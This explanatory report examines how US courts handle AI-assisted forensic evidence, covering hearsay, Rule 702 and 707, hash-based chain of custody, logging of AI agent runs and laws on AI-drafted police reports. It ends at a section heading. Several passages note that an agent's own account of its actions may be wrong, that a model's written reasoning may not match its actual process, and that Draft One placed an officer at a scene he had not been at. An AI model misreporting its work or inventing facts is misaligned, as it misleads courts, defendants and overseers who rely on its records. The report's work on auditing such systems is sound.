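# AI-Assisted Forensic Evidence in Court: Chain of Custody, Expert Testimony and Attribution

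## What does a court require of forensic evidence, and where does AI enter?

Forensic evidence is material, such as a fingerprint, a blood sample or the contents of a phone, that an examiner has studied with scientific or technical methods for use in a legal case. Digital forensics covers computers and the records they leave behind. Its tools have long copied, searched and displayed data, while a human examiner drew the conclusions. Examiners now also use AI systems, which are software trained on large amounts of data to sort, predict or write, and some of these systems also produce the conclusion. A conclusion such as "this account copied the files" is called a finding, to distinguish it from the evidence behind it.

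In United States federal courts, the Federal Rules of Evidence determine what a jury may hear. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) gives the text in force on December 1, 2024, which does not mention AI. Judges must therefore apply rules that took effect in 1975 to new tools. For help, they can consult Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in the reference manual on science that federal judges use.

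### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a company learns that someone has copied payroll records from one of its servers. The server's logs record every login, file opening and transfer, and the logs for the period run to two million lines. An investigator gives them to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The agent reads them all, flags forty events, links them to a former employee's account and drafts a report naming her as the person who took the records. The company wants to sue her, and a prosecutor is considering charges.

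### The hurdles

The party that offers an item of evidence is its proponent, and the party it is offered against is the opponent. The opponent can raise several objections before the jury sees the evidence.

Relevance is the easiest requirement to meet. Under Rule 401, an item is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. A log line recording that the former employee's account opened the payroll folder meets this test, while one about a printer fault does not.

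Authentication means showing that an item is what its proponent says it is. *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) starts from Rule 901(a), the same rule lawyers use for paper, when it covers emails, texts and digitally enhanced photographs. For example, an engineer could testify that she exported these logs from that server. Rule 902 also allows a qualified person to certify in writing that a system produces accurate records, or that a copy matches its source. Examiners usually show that a copy matches by comparing hashes, which are short values that software computes from a file. The company can authenticate the report as the agent's output even if the agent was wrong to name the former employee.

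Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the trial and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it, unless one of many exceptions applies, because the opponent cannot cross-examine the speaker. But under Rule 801 only a person can make a "statement", and neither a server nor an AI agent is a person. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably does not fit AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The result is slightly perverse, because the rule would normally keep out a memo in which a human analyst who never came to court wrote "she copied the files", but it may not keep out the same sentence written by an AI agent.

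The hearsay rule still applies to people's statements, and the payroll case contains several. One is the personnel record that assigns the account to the former employee, which the company would probably introduce under the exception for records of regular business activity. If the investigator signs the agent's draft, the draft arguably becomes his own statement and therefore subject to the hearsay rule.

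Opinions face a stricter test. An ordinary witness may give an opinion based only on what she perceived, not on scientific or technical knowledge. An opinion based on such knowledge requires an expert, and under Rule 702 the proponent must show the judge that the expert's knowledge will help the jury and that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. If an expert relies on the agent, the judge assesses the agent's work under Rule 702 as part of her opinion. If the company offers the output without an expert, it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies. Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap, but the Committee postponed the draft for further study in May 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the AI project.

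Finally, under Rule 403 a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time *substantially* outweighs its value as proof. The word "substantially" tilts the rule towards admission, but the agent's draft is still a decent candidate for exclusion because it names a defendant in fluent, confident prose that jurors may accept as a neutral machine's output. Out of a related concern, the Committee's draft note to Rule 707 suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

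Rule 1006 lets a party prove the content of voluminous records, such as two million log lines, with a summary or chart, provided the other side gets access to the originals. A table of the forty events, with the account, time and file exactly as the server logged them, fits that rule well. A column headed "theft" should not qualify, because a person or a program inferred that label and it does not appear in the logs.

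These requirements apply at trial. Under Rule 1101(d), the evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not apply to search warrants, arrest warrants, grand juries, bail or sentencing. So the agent's draft could help a prosecutor obtain a warrant for the former employee's laptop without meeting any of the tests above. Whatever the police then find on the laptop is new evidence that may matter far more at trial than the draft.

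### Who decides, and how sure they must be

The judge decides whether an item is admissible, meaning whether the jury, or a judge sitting without one, may consider it. The jury then decides the item's weight, meaning how much it should count. An opponent who fails to keep an item out can still attack it in front of the jury, as Rule 104(e) makes explicit. For example, the former employee might fail to keep the forty events out and then show that three colleagues knew her password.

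Much litigation is about whether a flaw in evidence affects its admissibility or only its weight. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, many courts had been treating the requirements of Rule 702 as questions of weight for the jury, which is partly why rulemakers amended the rule in 2023. The distinction matters more for AI output. Jurors can watch an expert struggle under cross-examination and discount her testimony. Because a machine can't be cross-examined, the opponent has to challenge its output with other material, such as error data or a rival expert, and that costs money.

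Three standards of proof recur in this field. The lowest is evidence sufficient to support a finding, under which the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find a fact true. The leading case is *Huddleston v. United States* (1988, reproduced on FindLaw). Guy Huddleston had sold stolen videocassette tapes and denied knowing about the theft. Prosecutors wanted the jury to hear that he had also been selling new televisions from the same supplier for $28 each, which was evidence against him only if the televisions were stolen too. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the trial judge did not need to find that they were stolen, because jurors could reasonably infer it from the price, the quantity on offer, the missing bill of sale and Huddleston's part in the other sales. The Court added that a judge must consider all the evidence together, since items too weak to prove a point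 alone may prove it in combination.

Authentication uses this low standard. If the engineer testifies that the logs came from the payroll server, that is normally enough, even if the defence disputes it. The standard is low because, according to a committee comment on Minnesota's equivalent rule, a judge who settled such facts alone would take over much of the jury's job.

Preponderance of the evidence means more likely than not. The Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that judges should apply this standard to preliminary facts on which admissibility depends, and Rule 702 now states it explicitly. A plaintiff must also meet it to win an ordinary civil case. If the company calls an expert, it would therefore have to meet the standard twice, first before the judge to have the testimony admitted and then before the jury on the whole claim.

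The Committee wants to change how these two standards apply to relevance. At present the lower standard applies to relevance that depends on some further fact, a category that Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, "Conditional Relevance," May Not Be Dead*, traces to committee notes of 1972. Other questions of relevance technically fall under the higher standard, which makes little sense. The proposed text of Rule 104 would make preponderance the stated standard for admissibility generally, but the only test for relevance would be whether a jury could reasonably find the item relevant. Authentication would keep its own low standard under Rule 901. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (2026) lists Rule 104 among the changes open for comment.

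A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Ninth Circuit's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, defines this as proof that leaves jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt. The proof need not remove all possible doubt. A reasonable doubt can also come from a lack of evidence. This standard applies to guilt, not to the admission of each exhibit. The forty events may therefore be admitted easily and win the company its civil case, but still leave a criminal jury unconvinced that the former employee was at the keyboard.

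### Four uses of AI

AI enters a forensic examination in four ways, and the agent in the payroll case did all of them in one run.

Triage is sorting a large body of data to decide what a person will look at first. The agent cut two million lines to forty, which the investigator can easily check by reading them. If one turns out to be a scheduled backup, he crosses it off, and the agent's reason for flagging it no longer matters. This check does not catch a line that the agent passed over, such as a login to the same account from a city where the former employee has never been. To find such a line, the investigator has to run his own searches or read a sample of the unflagged lines. The defence will want the chance to do the same, and all the lines are still available for either side to read.

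Extraction and enhancement turn data into a form that people can use. Software recovers a deleted file, transcribes a recording, sharpens a photograph or, in the payroll case, converts raw log lines into a readable timeline. A person can compare the result with the source and will see at once if the agent has put a login in the wrong time zone. Enhancement is harder to check when the software adds detail that was not in the source. For example, software may have estimated the missing pixels in a sharpened number plate, and comparing it with the blurred original cannot show whether the estimate is right.

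An inference is a claim about something the data do not directly show, such as that two faces match, that a certain flaw let the intruder in, or that a certain person did it. The agent made an inference when it moved from the account to the woman. It made another if some of the forty lines do not contain the account's name and it assigned them by their timing or pattern. If every line contains the name, the agent only had to read them. Opening a file cannot confirm an inference. A person can only ask how the system reached it and how often the system errs on such questions, and the witness in court may know neither. The Committee gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

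How often parties offer AI evidence without an expert is disputed. The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) reports that in civil cases a party offering an AI damages projection or an AI-enhanced accounting report usually has to show only relevance and authentication. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the Committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. But testimony that U.S. Courts (2026) published for a January hearing describes a case-law search that found no attempt to offer *generative* AI conclusions without an expert. Both accounts can be true, because some AI evidence, such as facial recognition, is not generative, and many evidentiary disputes never produce a written opinion that a search would find.

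The prose of a drafted report can hide an inference, even though drafting looks like the most clerical of the four and a person can check the report against the evidence sentence by sentence. Within one paragraph, a drafting system can go from "the account downloaded the file," which describes a log line, to "she downloaded the file," which accuses a person. An investigator who has checked the forty events and then signs the draft may be vouching for an inference he never examined.

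An output's category also depends on how it is used. A flag is triage if the investigator uses it only to decide where to look, but it becomes an opinion if he tells the jury that "the system identified forty acts of theft".

### Two numbers for an inference

Nobody can check an inference by opening a file, so arguments about it tend to turn to error rates. A tool's false positive rate is the share of cases with nothing to find in which it reports something anyway. A low rate can mislead when the tool checks many items. Suppose the agent wrongly flags one innocent log line in 100,000. Nearly all of the two million lines are innocent, so it would raise about twenty false flags, half of the forty.

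Forensic experts use a likelihood ratio to compare two hypotheses, such as "the former employee did it" and "a colleague did it". The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. Suppose a tool compares the intruder's activity with employees' working habits, and reports a match for the guilty person 90 percent of the time and for an innocent person 1 percent of the time. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 90, but that does not make the former employee 90 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. If any of 200 employees could have done it and nothing else singles her out, the tool would be expected to match about two innocent people as well, so the chance that she is guilty is roughly one in three.

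Experts disagree about whether this ratio should be used in court at all. *NIST urges caution in use of courtroom evidence presentation method* (2017) reports a warning from two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that the ratio can let an expert's personal preferences into the testimony and distort the evidence for a jury. In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, Lund and Iyer (2022) raise the more practical problem that the forensic literature covers at length how an expert should calculate the ratio, but has very little on what a juror should do with it.

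## How is digital evidence shown to be unaltered when software does the examining?

Lawyers usually bring a copy of a hard disk to court rather than the disk itself, so someone has to show that nothing changed along the way. They do this with the chain of custody, the documented history of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. For a knife, that history is mostly signatures on a bag, but digital evidence needs more care because anyone can edit a file without leaving a visible mark. Just starting a seized laptop also changes many of its files.

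Forensic examiners had a routine for showing that digital evidence was unaltered long before AI systems arrived. It protects the data well but covers the examination less thoroughly, since the examiner could always describe her own work on the witness stand.

### From seizure to storage

The main international guideline, ISO/IEC 27037, dates from 2012 and covers how to identify, collect, copy and preserve digital evidence. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests forensic tools, and a practitioner group, the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), writes procedures. SWGDE's *Current Documents* include guides on topics as specific as car infotainment systems, and its *Drafts Released For Comment* include a June 2025 version of its best practices for collecting digital evidence.

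Suppose in the payroll case the police get their warrant and seize the former employee's laptop. The officer photographs it, notes the serial number and whether it was running, and seals it in a labelled bag. If it was running, she has to choose between cutting the power, which wipes the memory and may lock an encrypted disk, and leaving it on, which lets it keep changing its own files.

In the laboratory, an examiner connects the disk through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read the disk but not write to it. He copies every sector, including the apparently empty ones, which often still hold deleted files. The copying software computes hashes of the disk and the copy, and he checks that they match. He then stores the disk and works on a second copy, so that he can make another if he damages it.

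The examiner logs each step with the tool, its version, the time and the result. Under ISO/IEC 27037, the custody record should show who had access to the evidence, when and where, why they took it out of storage, and any unavoidable change, with the name of the person responsible and the reason for it. Before trial, someone hashes the stored copy again.

The company cannot switch off the payroll server for a day to copy its disks, so the engineer has to export the logs while the server runs. The export may add a few lines to the logs. The standard allows this if the person handling the evidence can justify it and records what changed. The engineer should also hash the exported file immediately.

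ISO/IEC 27037 also calls for the work to be repeatable and reproducible. Work is repeatable if the same procedure gives the same result with the same tools under the same conditions. It is reproducible if the same method still gives that result with different tools under different conditions. Copying a disk normally passes both tests, but an AI agent may fail even the repeatability test, which is the easier of the two.

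### What a matching hash proves

SHA-256 is the hash function that examiners now use most. These are its values for the words "hello" and "Hello":

```
hello  2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
Hello  185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

In a computer's memory the two words differ by a single bit, yet their hashes look nothing alike. There are about 10^77 possible SHA-256 values, and nobody is known to have found two different files that share one. So if the engineer's export and the copy on an expert's desk six months later have the same 64-character hash, they are the same file for any practical purpose. The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 give less assurance, because researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash.

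A hash match is not evidence of what happened to a file before it was first hashed. If an intruder with administrator rights deleted lines from the log on Sunday and the engineer exported it on Monday, every later copy will match her hash but lack the deleted lines. A match also cannot establish whether the server's clock was an hour slow or whether an agent read the preserved file correctly.

Where the engineer records the hash also matters, because someone who can alter both the file and the custody record can compute a new hash and enter that instead. The company can easily rule this out by sending the hash to the former employee's lawyer on the day of the export.

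### A certificate instead of a witness

Until December 2017, a party in federal court often had to call a witness to establish that a log or a disk copy was genuine, even when nobody seriously disputed it. Two additions to Rule 902 then introduced written certificates. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that "produces an accurate result". Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, where a process of digital identification authenticates the copy. The rulemakers' note gives the comparison of hashes as the normal process. (India's evidence statute goes further and puts the hash into the certificate itself.)

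In the payroll case, the engineer could certify under Rule 902(13) that the server's logging system records logins accurately, and the examiner could certify under Rule 902(14) that his copy matches her export. The company has to give the other side reasonable written notice and let it inspect the records and the certificates.

The certificates establish only authenticity. The Sixth Amendment further limits how prosecutors can use them, because it gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use analysts' certificates in place of live testimony to prove that a substance was cocaine, though it accepted that a clerk may certify a copy of an existing record. Certifying that two hashes match is close to the clerk's job, while certifying that the agent flagged the right forty events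 is much closer to the analyst's.

The wording of Rule 902(13) does not obviously exclude the agent's list, since the agent is an electronic process and the list is a record it generated. But whoever signs the certification must be qualified to say that the process produces an accurate result, and an investigator who typed a request into a hosted agent has very little basis for saying so.

### What AI adds

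If the defence doubts the result of an ordinary keyword search, its expert can check it by running the same search on the same data. A language model given the same data and instructions may produce a different result. It writes by computing a probability for each possible next fragment of text and then, usually, drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest fragment. At zero the model should always pick the likeliest, but the output of hosted services can vary even then. Their hardware rounds numbers as it adds them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change with the number of other requests being handled. When two fragments are nearly tied, this small difference can change which one is picked, and all the text that follows builds on that choice. An agent that began one examination by searching for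 night-time logins might begin the next by searching for large transfers, and finish with different findings.

The model an examiner used may also have been changed or withdrawn by the time of the trial. Providers update hosted models, sometimes without changing the name, and a criminal case can take years to get through trial and appeal. An examiner can avoid this by running a model on her own computer, hashing the model file and keeping it with the evidence.

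In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) examined three popular programs for running models locally and recovered plain-text histories of users' prompts and detailed logs of which models had run. He had suspects' computers in mind, but a defence expert could use the same kinds of traces on an examiner's machine to check whether the examiner's log is complete. Models distributed for local use often come in several compressed versions that differ in ability, so the log has to identify the exact file. Version details are easy to get wrong. Murtuza's own software list gives LM Studio as version 0.3.24, but the installer's filename contains 0.2.22. An automatic update may account for the difference, but someone would have to explain that in court, which is a good reason to let software record the version numbers.

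An AI agent that runs several hundred commands on a live server may alter the evidence by creating temporary files, installing a missing program or restarting a service. Examiners can still protect the original in the traditional way, by giving the agent a read-only copy in a disposable environment. The software that executes the agent's commands should log them in a place the agent cannot write to, because the agent's own account of what it did may be wrong.

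A model can alter evidence more subtly by cleaning up data. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026) had a model extract names, email addresses and other items from a phone's databases and print a cleaned-up version of each. It got 40 of 42 right. In the example they print, a Snapchat row contains an email address that begins "heisenbergercarro", but the cleaned-up version begins "heisenbergcarro" and has a confidence score of 10 out of 10. It is unclear whether the model or someone preparing the paper dropped the two letters. Either way, an investigator who demanded records for the shortened address would be asking about the wrong account.

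Khatiwala and colleagues give every result an identifier that leads back to its source row, so a person can compare the two. The identifier consists of eight characters from a SHA-256 hash of the device number, file path and database name, followed by the table name and the row number. It doesn't depend on the row's content, so it would stay the same if someone rewrote a message stored there. The examiner therefore still needs an ordinary hash of the data to show that it hasn't been altered.

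### What the record of the payroll run should hold

A record of automated steps logs what a software tool or AI system was given, what it did and what it returned. Another expert can use parts of this record to rerun the process. The other parts only allow an audit, in which the expert reads what happened and checks it against the evidence.

| What to keep | In the payroll case | What it allows |
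|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the inputs | The log export, the staff list and anything else the agent read | Rerun |
| Model and version | The provider's exact version name, or a hash of the model file | Rerun, while the model is available |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, the tools the agent could use | Rerun |
| Full prompts | The investigator's instructions and any standing instructions from the vendor | Rerun |
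| Tool calls | Every command in order, with the time and the tool's version | Rerun of the commands, without the model |
| Raw outputs | What each command returned and everything the model wrote | Audit |
| Discarded results | Abandoned runs, rejected suspects, events the agent dropped | Audit |
| Human edits | The agent's draft, the signed report and who changed what | Audit |
| Sign-off | Who checked which events against the log, and when | Audit |

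The tool calls are probably the most useful entry in the agent's log. Most of them will have been ordinary searches, which a defence expert can run again on the hashed export without using AI. If the log records that a command returned forty lines and the rerun returns thirty-eight, she has found a real problem. Rerunning the commands does not reproduce the agent's decision to search for those things or its interpretation of lines that did not contain the account's name. The model's written reasoning is a clue to both, but such explanations do not always match the process that produced the answer.

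If the model is still available, she can also run the whole examination twenty times. Suppose the agent names the former employee in nineteen runs and a contractor in one. That result is useful, but it measures only how consistent the agent is, and the agent could have made the same mistake in all nineteen runs.

Investigators are most likely to leave out the discarded results. Suppose the investigator's first run implicated the contractor, he thought this implausible and reworded the prompt, and the second run implicated the former employee. A report that described only the second run would be badly misleading, even though every sentence in it was accurate. The software can also discard results. Khatiwala and colleagues' prompt told the model to score its confidence in each item and keep only those scoring five or more, so the person reading the results never sees an item that scored four,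 even if it would have cleared someone.

If the product does not keep this record, nobody can assemble it afterwards. Forensic Focus' *Managing GenAI Risk In Police Investigations* advises police forces to include the logging and export of prompts and outputs in their vendor contracts. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' draft note to proposed Rule 707 also treats records and reproducibility as a factor for the judge.

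### Transcripts that both sides sign

The company that is suing also holds the agent's log. If it used a hosted model, the provider has a copy too, but the provider controls what it stores and displays. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, point out that screenshots are easy to forge and that a shared link to a conversation often leads to text the provider can still change. Courts already see such records. The affidavit in *United States v. Rinderknecht* cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of his intent. Xing and colleagues propose that the user and the provider jointly sign the conversation history in a form that exposes later changes.

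Their system starts from a single exchange, meaning one message from the user and the model's answer. Software hashes the exchange together with its metadata and the hash of the exchange before it:

h₃ = SHA-256(message 3, answer 3, metadata 3, h₂)

(The formula uses SHA-256 for illustration.) If someone edits exchange 3, its hash changes and no longer matches the one included in exchange 4, so the last hash in the chain can be used to check the whole conversation. When a user rewords an earlier question or asks for another answer, the system starts a new branch with its own chain and keeps the old one.

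A Merkle tree then reduces many chains to one value. Software hashes the final values of the branches in pairs and repeats the process on the results until a single value, the root, remains. It does the same with the roots of all the conversations in an account, and the user and the provider both sign the final root. In an account with 1,000 conversations, proving that a particular one belongs to the signed history takes only about ten hashes.

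When a user deletes a conversation, the system replaces it in the tree with a marker that preserves a hash of the earlier state, so the deletion leaves a trace. The user's devices also exchange signed roots. If the provider shows one history to her phone and another to her laptop, she has two conflicting roots signed by the provider. To share part of a conversation, she and the provider sign a separate short chain, which the recipient can check without relying on the provider's website. In a test with 21 kilobytes of text, the security data added 0.9 percent to storage, and the main operations took a few milliseconds or less.

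Xing and colleagues say they do not try to verify the model's reasoning. A signed transcript of the payroll run would prove that the agent wrote "she copied the files" at a certain point, in answer to a certain prompt, but not that she copied them.

The scheme also needs the provider's cooperation, and the two signatures are useful only if the signers have different interests. If the company ran the model on its own servers, it would hold both keys and could build a new history with valid signatures. Giving each root to an outsider when it is created would largely prevent this. The signed history covers only one account, so it would not show that the investigator had asked the same question from another account and got an unfavorable answer.

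### Police reports drafted by AI

So far legislators have mostly dealt with a narrower kind of record, police reports that software drafts from body-camera recordings. The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the software works from a transcript of the audio and leaves marked gaps where the recording lacked the information. The officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include. Some departments have it insert obvious errors, which officers must remove before they can submit the report.

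Reading a finished report is a poor way to find out whether a machine drafted it. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) describes a study in which 92 experienced police supervisors assessed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, and identified those 20 no better than chance. Policing Insight reports that even chiefs whose departments used the product did not know which reports it had drafted, because officers pasted the text into reports they presented as their own.

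Axon's Draft One made this problem worse by design. In July 2025 the digital-rights group EFF reported that the software kept neither its first draft nor any later version, so there was no record of which words the computer wrote. Axon presented this as a convenience, and another EFF article quotes the company's assurance that "you don't have to worry about extra copies floating around".

Utah legislated first, with a law that BillTrack50 (2025) records as taking effect in May 2025. The text, in the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), requires a disclaimer in any police record that contains AI-generated content, and requires the author to certify that he or she has read the record and reviewed it for accuracy. The law does not require anyone to keep a draft.

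California's SB 524, in force since January 2026 and published in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*, requires police reports written with AI to name every program used and state prominently that AI wrote them in full or in part. AGORA's *California SB 524* gives the full text. The officer must sign to verify that he or she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used as input. No draft counts as the officer's statement, which should keep officers from being cross-examined on an AI draft as if they had written it. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the law's sponsor was the California Public Defenders Association, whose members would be requesting the drafts.

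EFF noted that under the first-draft rule, departments had to get Axon to change Draft One, save the drafts themselves, or drop the product. Axon seems to have responded, since its May 2026 guide lists an "original AI-generated draft retention report" among the administrative functions. But the guide also states that the system does not store the extra details officers type or dictate. The audit trail shows only that they supplied some. If a first draft describes a driver as unsteady on his feet and nobody on the recording mentions it, a defence lawyer who obtains the draft still cannot tell whether the officer entered that detail or the software made it up.

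SB 524 does not close this gap, because its audit trail does not have to include the officer's notes, the settings or the model's version. A lawyer can therefore audit only part of the process and cannot rerun any of it. The law also defines AI narrowly, covering systems that write narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It would apparently not apply if a police analyst had an agent read two million log lines and write up the result, as in the payroll case.

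Later bills have tried to add requirements. A bill before the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would require reports to mark AI-written passages where technically feasible. According to PolicyRisk's *VA HB1294*, a summary that lists the bill for the 2027 session, the audit trail would also have to record every change after the first draft. A 2026 Utah bill would have made agencies publish which safeguard settings they require and which ones officers may switch off. It passed the Senate 28 to 0 but died in the House in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). CNA (2026), a research organisation, mentions draft retention only for California in its comparison of the rules in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah. Wyoming, where three police departments are testing AI tools, has no rule on disclosure or drafts, according to SmarterArticles.

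### When part of the record is missing

Federal courts usually treat a break in an ordinary chain of custody as a matter of weight, so the jury hears about a missing signature, for example, and decides how much it weakens the evidence. Much less law covers missing AI records. SB 524 sets no penalty and does not make a non-compliant report inadmissible. Virginia's bill would let the state's attorney general and local residents sue an agency that broke the rules.

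The general law on lost evidence is fairly forgiving. In civil cases, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information that it should have kept for litigation, and nothing can replace it. The judge may then order whatever is needed to cure the harm to the other side, but may tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. The company in the payroll case was planning to sue from the start, so it should have saved the agent's log before any automatic deletion. Criminal defendants have a harder task, because under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) the loss of potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. A department whose software never saved drafts can answer a claim of bad faith by saying that it followed its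 normal practice.

Judges can still count a sparse record against the witness. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, noted in a footnote to an opinion about immigration agents' use of force that an agent had given ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asked it to write the narrative of his report. Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT in this way undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the body-camera footage.

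Some official guidance has come from the people who use the reports. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) tells staff to put the disclosure on every page, which is slightly stricter than the statute. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* quotes a September 2024 memo in which prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused AI-assisted narratives "for now" after Draft One placed an officer at a scene where he had not been. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes theirs as the first US prosecutors' office to announce such a refusal. Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026) reports that in November the prosecutors for Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI in written narratives.

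These measures depend on somebody knowing that AI was used. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes officers writing in reports that they "identified the suspect vehicle" after reviewing footage, when an algorithm had picked it out. The defence then receives the evidence that the police found later, but has no reason to question how they were led to it. California's law does not help, because it requires no disclosure from an officer who writes the whole report himself.

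## How does a judge decide whether an expert's method is reliable?

Suppose the company in the payroll case hires a forensic examiner, who reads the AI agent's report, agrees with it, and plans to testify that the former employee copied the files. If the investigator kept a full record of the run, both sides can see what the agent did, but they can't tell from the record whether an agent that works this way usually gets the right answer. The judge has to decide that before the jury hears the examiner.

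### From Frye to Kumho Tire

The oldest American test of an expert's method comes from a murder case, *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye wanted the jury to hear that he had passed a blood-pressure test for lying, a forerunner of the polygraph. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed. It held that the principle behind scientific evidence must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

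Under *Frye*, a judge only has to find out what specialists think of a technique, not evaluate the science. This is convenient, but it keeps out sound new techniques until their field accepts them, and it can let in poor old ones if everyone who practises them believes in them.

The Supreme Court replaced this test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with serious birth defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical resemblance to substances known to cause defects, and a reanalysis of the published human data. The lower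 courts excluded these opinions because the methods were not generally accepted.

The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced *Frye*. A judge must instead decide whether the expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and whether it fits the facts of the case. The Court suggested some questions to ask:

- Can someone test the technique, and has anyone done so?
- Have other scientists reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
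- What is its known or potential rate of error?
- Do standards control how people use it?
- Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

The Court called the inquiry flexible and made none of the questions decisive. The families gained little from the change, because the appeals court excluded their experts again in 1995 under the new test.

Two later decisions clarified the judge's role. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, chemicals in the equipment he serviced. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice injected with massive doses developed a different kind of tumour. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. It also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only if the trial judge abused their discretion. Two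 judges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same method, and both rulings may stand.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a minivan tyre blew out and a passenger died in the crash. The family's expert inspected the tyre by sight and touch. His rule was that a tyre with fewer than two of four signs of misuse must have been defective. The Court found no indication that anyone else in the industry used this rule. It held that judges must check the reliability of technical and experience-based experts as well as scientists, using whichever of the *Daubert* questions help. An expert must bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that people in the field use in their ordinary work. Digital forensic examiners are technical experts, so the decision covers the examiner in the payroll case even if log analysis isn't considered a science.

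These decisions interpret federal rules, so state courts, which handle most criminal trials, are free to differ. Most states have adopted *Daubert* or something close to it. California, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington still use some version of *Frye*. *Baby Did a Bad Bad Thing So She Can't Be Executor*, a digest of estate cases from the law firm Hodgson Russ, explains that New York does too. Minnesota's state courts use *Frye* but also require that the test in the particular case was reliable.

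### Rule 702 since 2023

In federal court a judge now starts from Rule 702, which absorbed much of this case law in 2000. The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The proponent must then show the judge that, more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
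- (c) the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

The words "more likely than not" were added to Rule 702 in December 2023. Until then the rule did not state the *Bourjaily* standard, as the Federalist Society's *Admitting Expert Evidence Under Rule 702* pointed out while the change was pending. Many judges left parts (b) and (d) to the jury, which the rulemakers thought was wrong.

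Suppose the agent in the payroll case read only half of the log because the file was too long for it. Before 2023, some judges would have let the examiner testify and told the defence to bring up the missing half in cross-examination. Now the company must first persuade the judge that half the log is probably enough to support the examiner's opinion.

The 2023 amendment also changed part (d), which used to require that the expert had applied the method reliably and now requires that the opinion itself reflect a reliable application of the method. The rulemakers were thinking of experts who use a decent method and then claim too much for it, such as forensic examiners who say they are 100 percent certain. In the payroll case, the examiner might carefully prove that the account copied the files and then testify that the former employee copied them.

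Because the preponderance standard was written into Rule 702 alone, lawyers could argue that its absence from the other rules was significant. Partly for this reason, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules unanimously approved a proposed sentence on preponderance in Rule 104(a) for public comment in May 2026. According to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), published on August 14, the change could take effect on December 1, 2028, at the earliest. It would not affect expert testimony, because Rule 702 already states the standard.

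### The examiner who adopts the agent's conclusion

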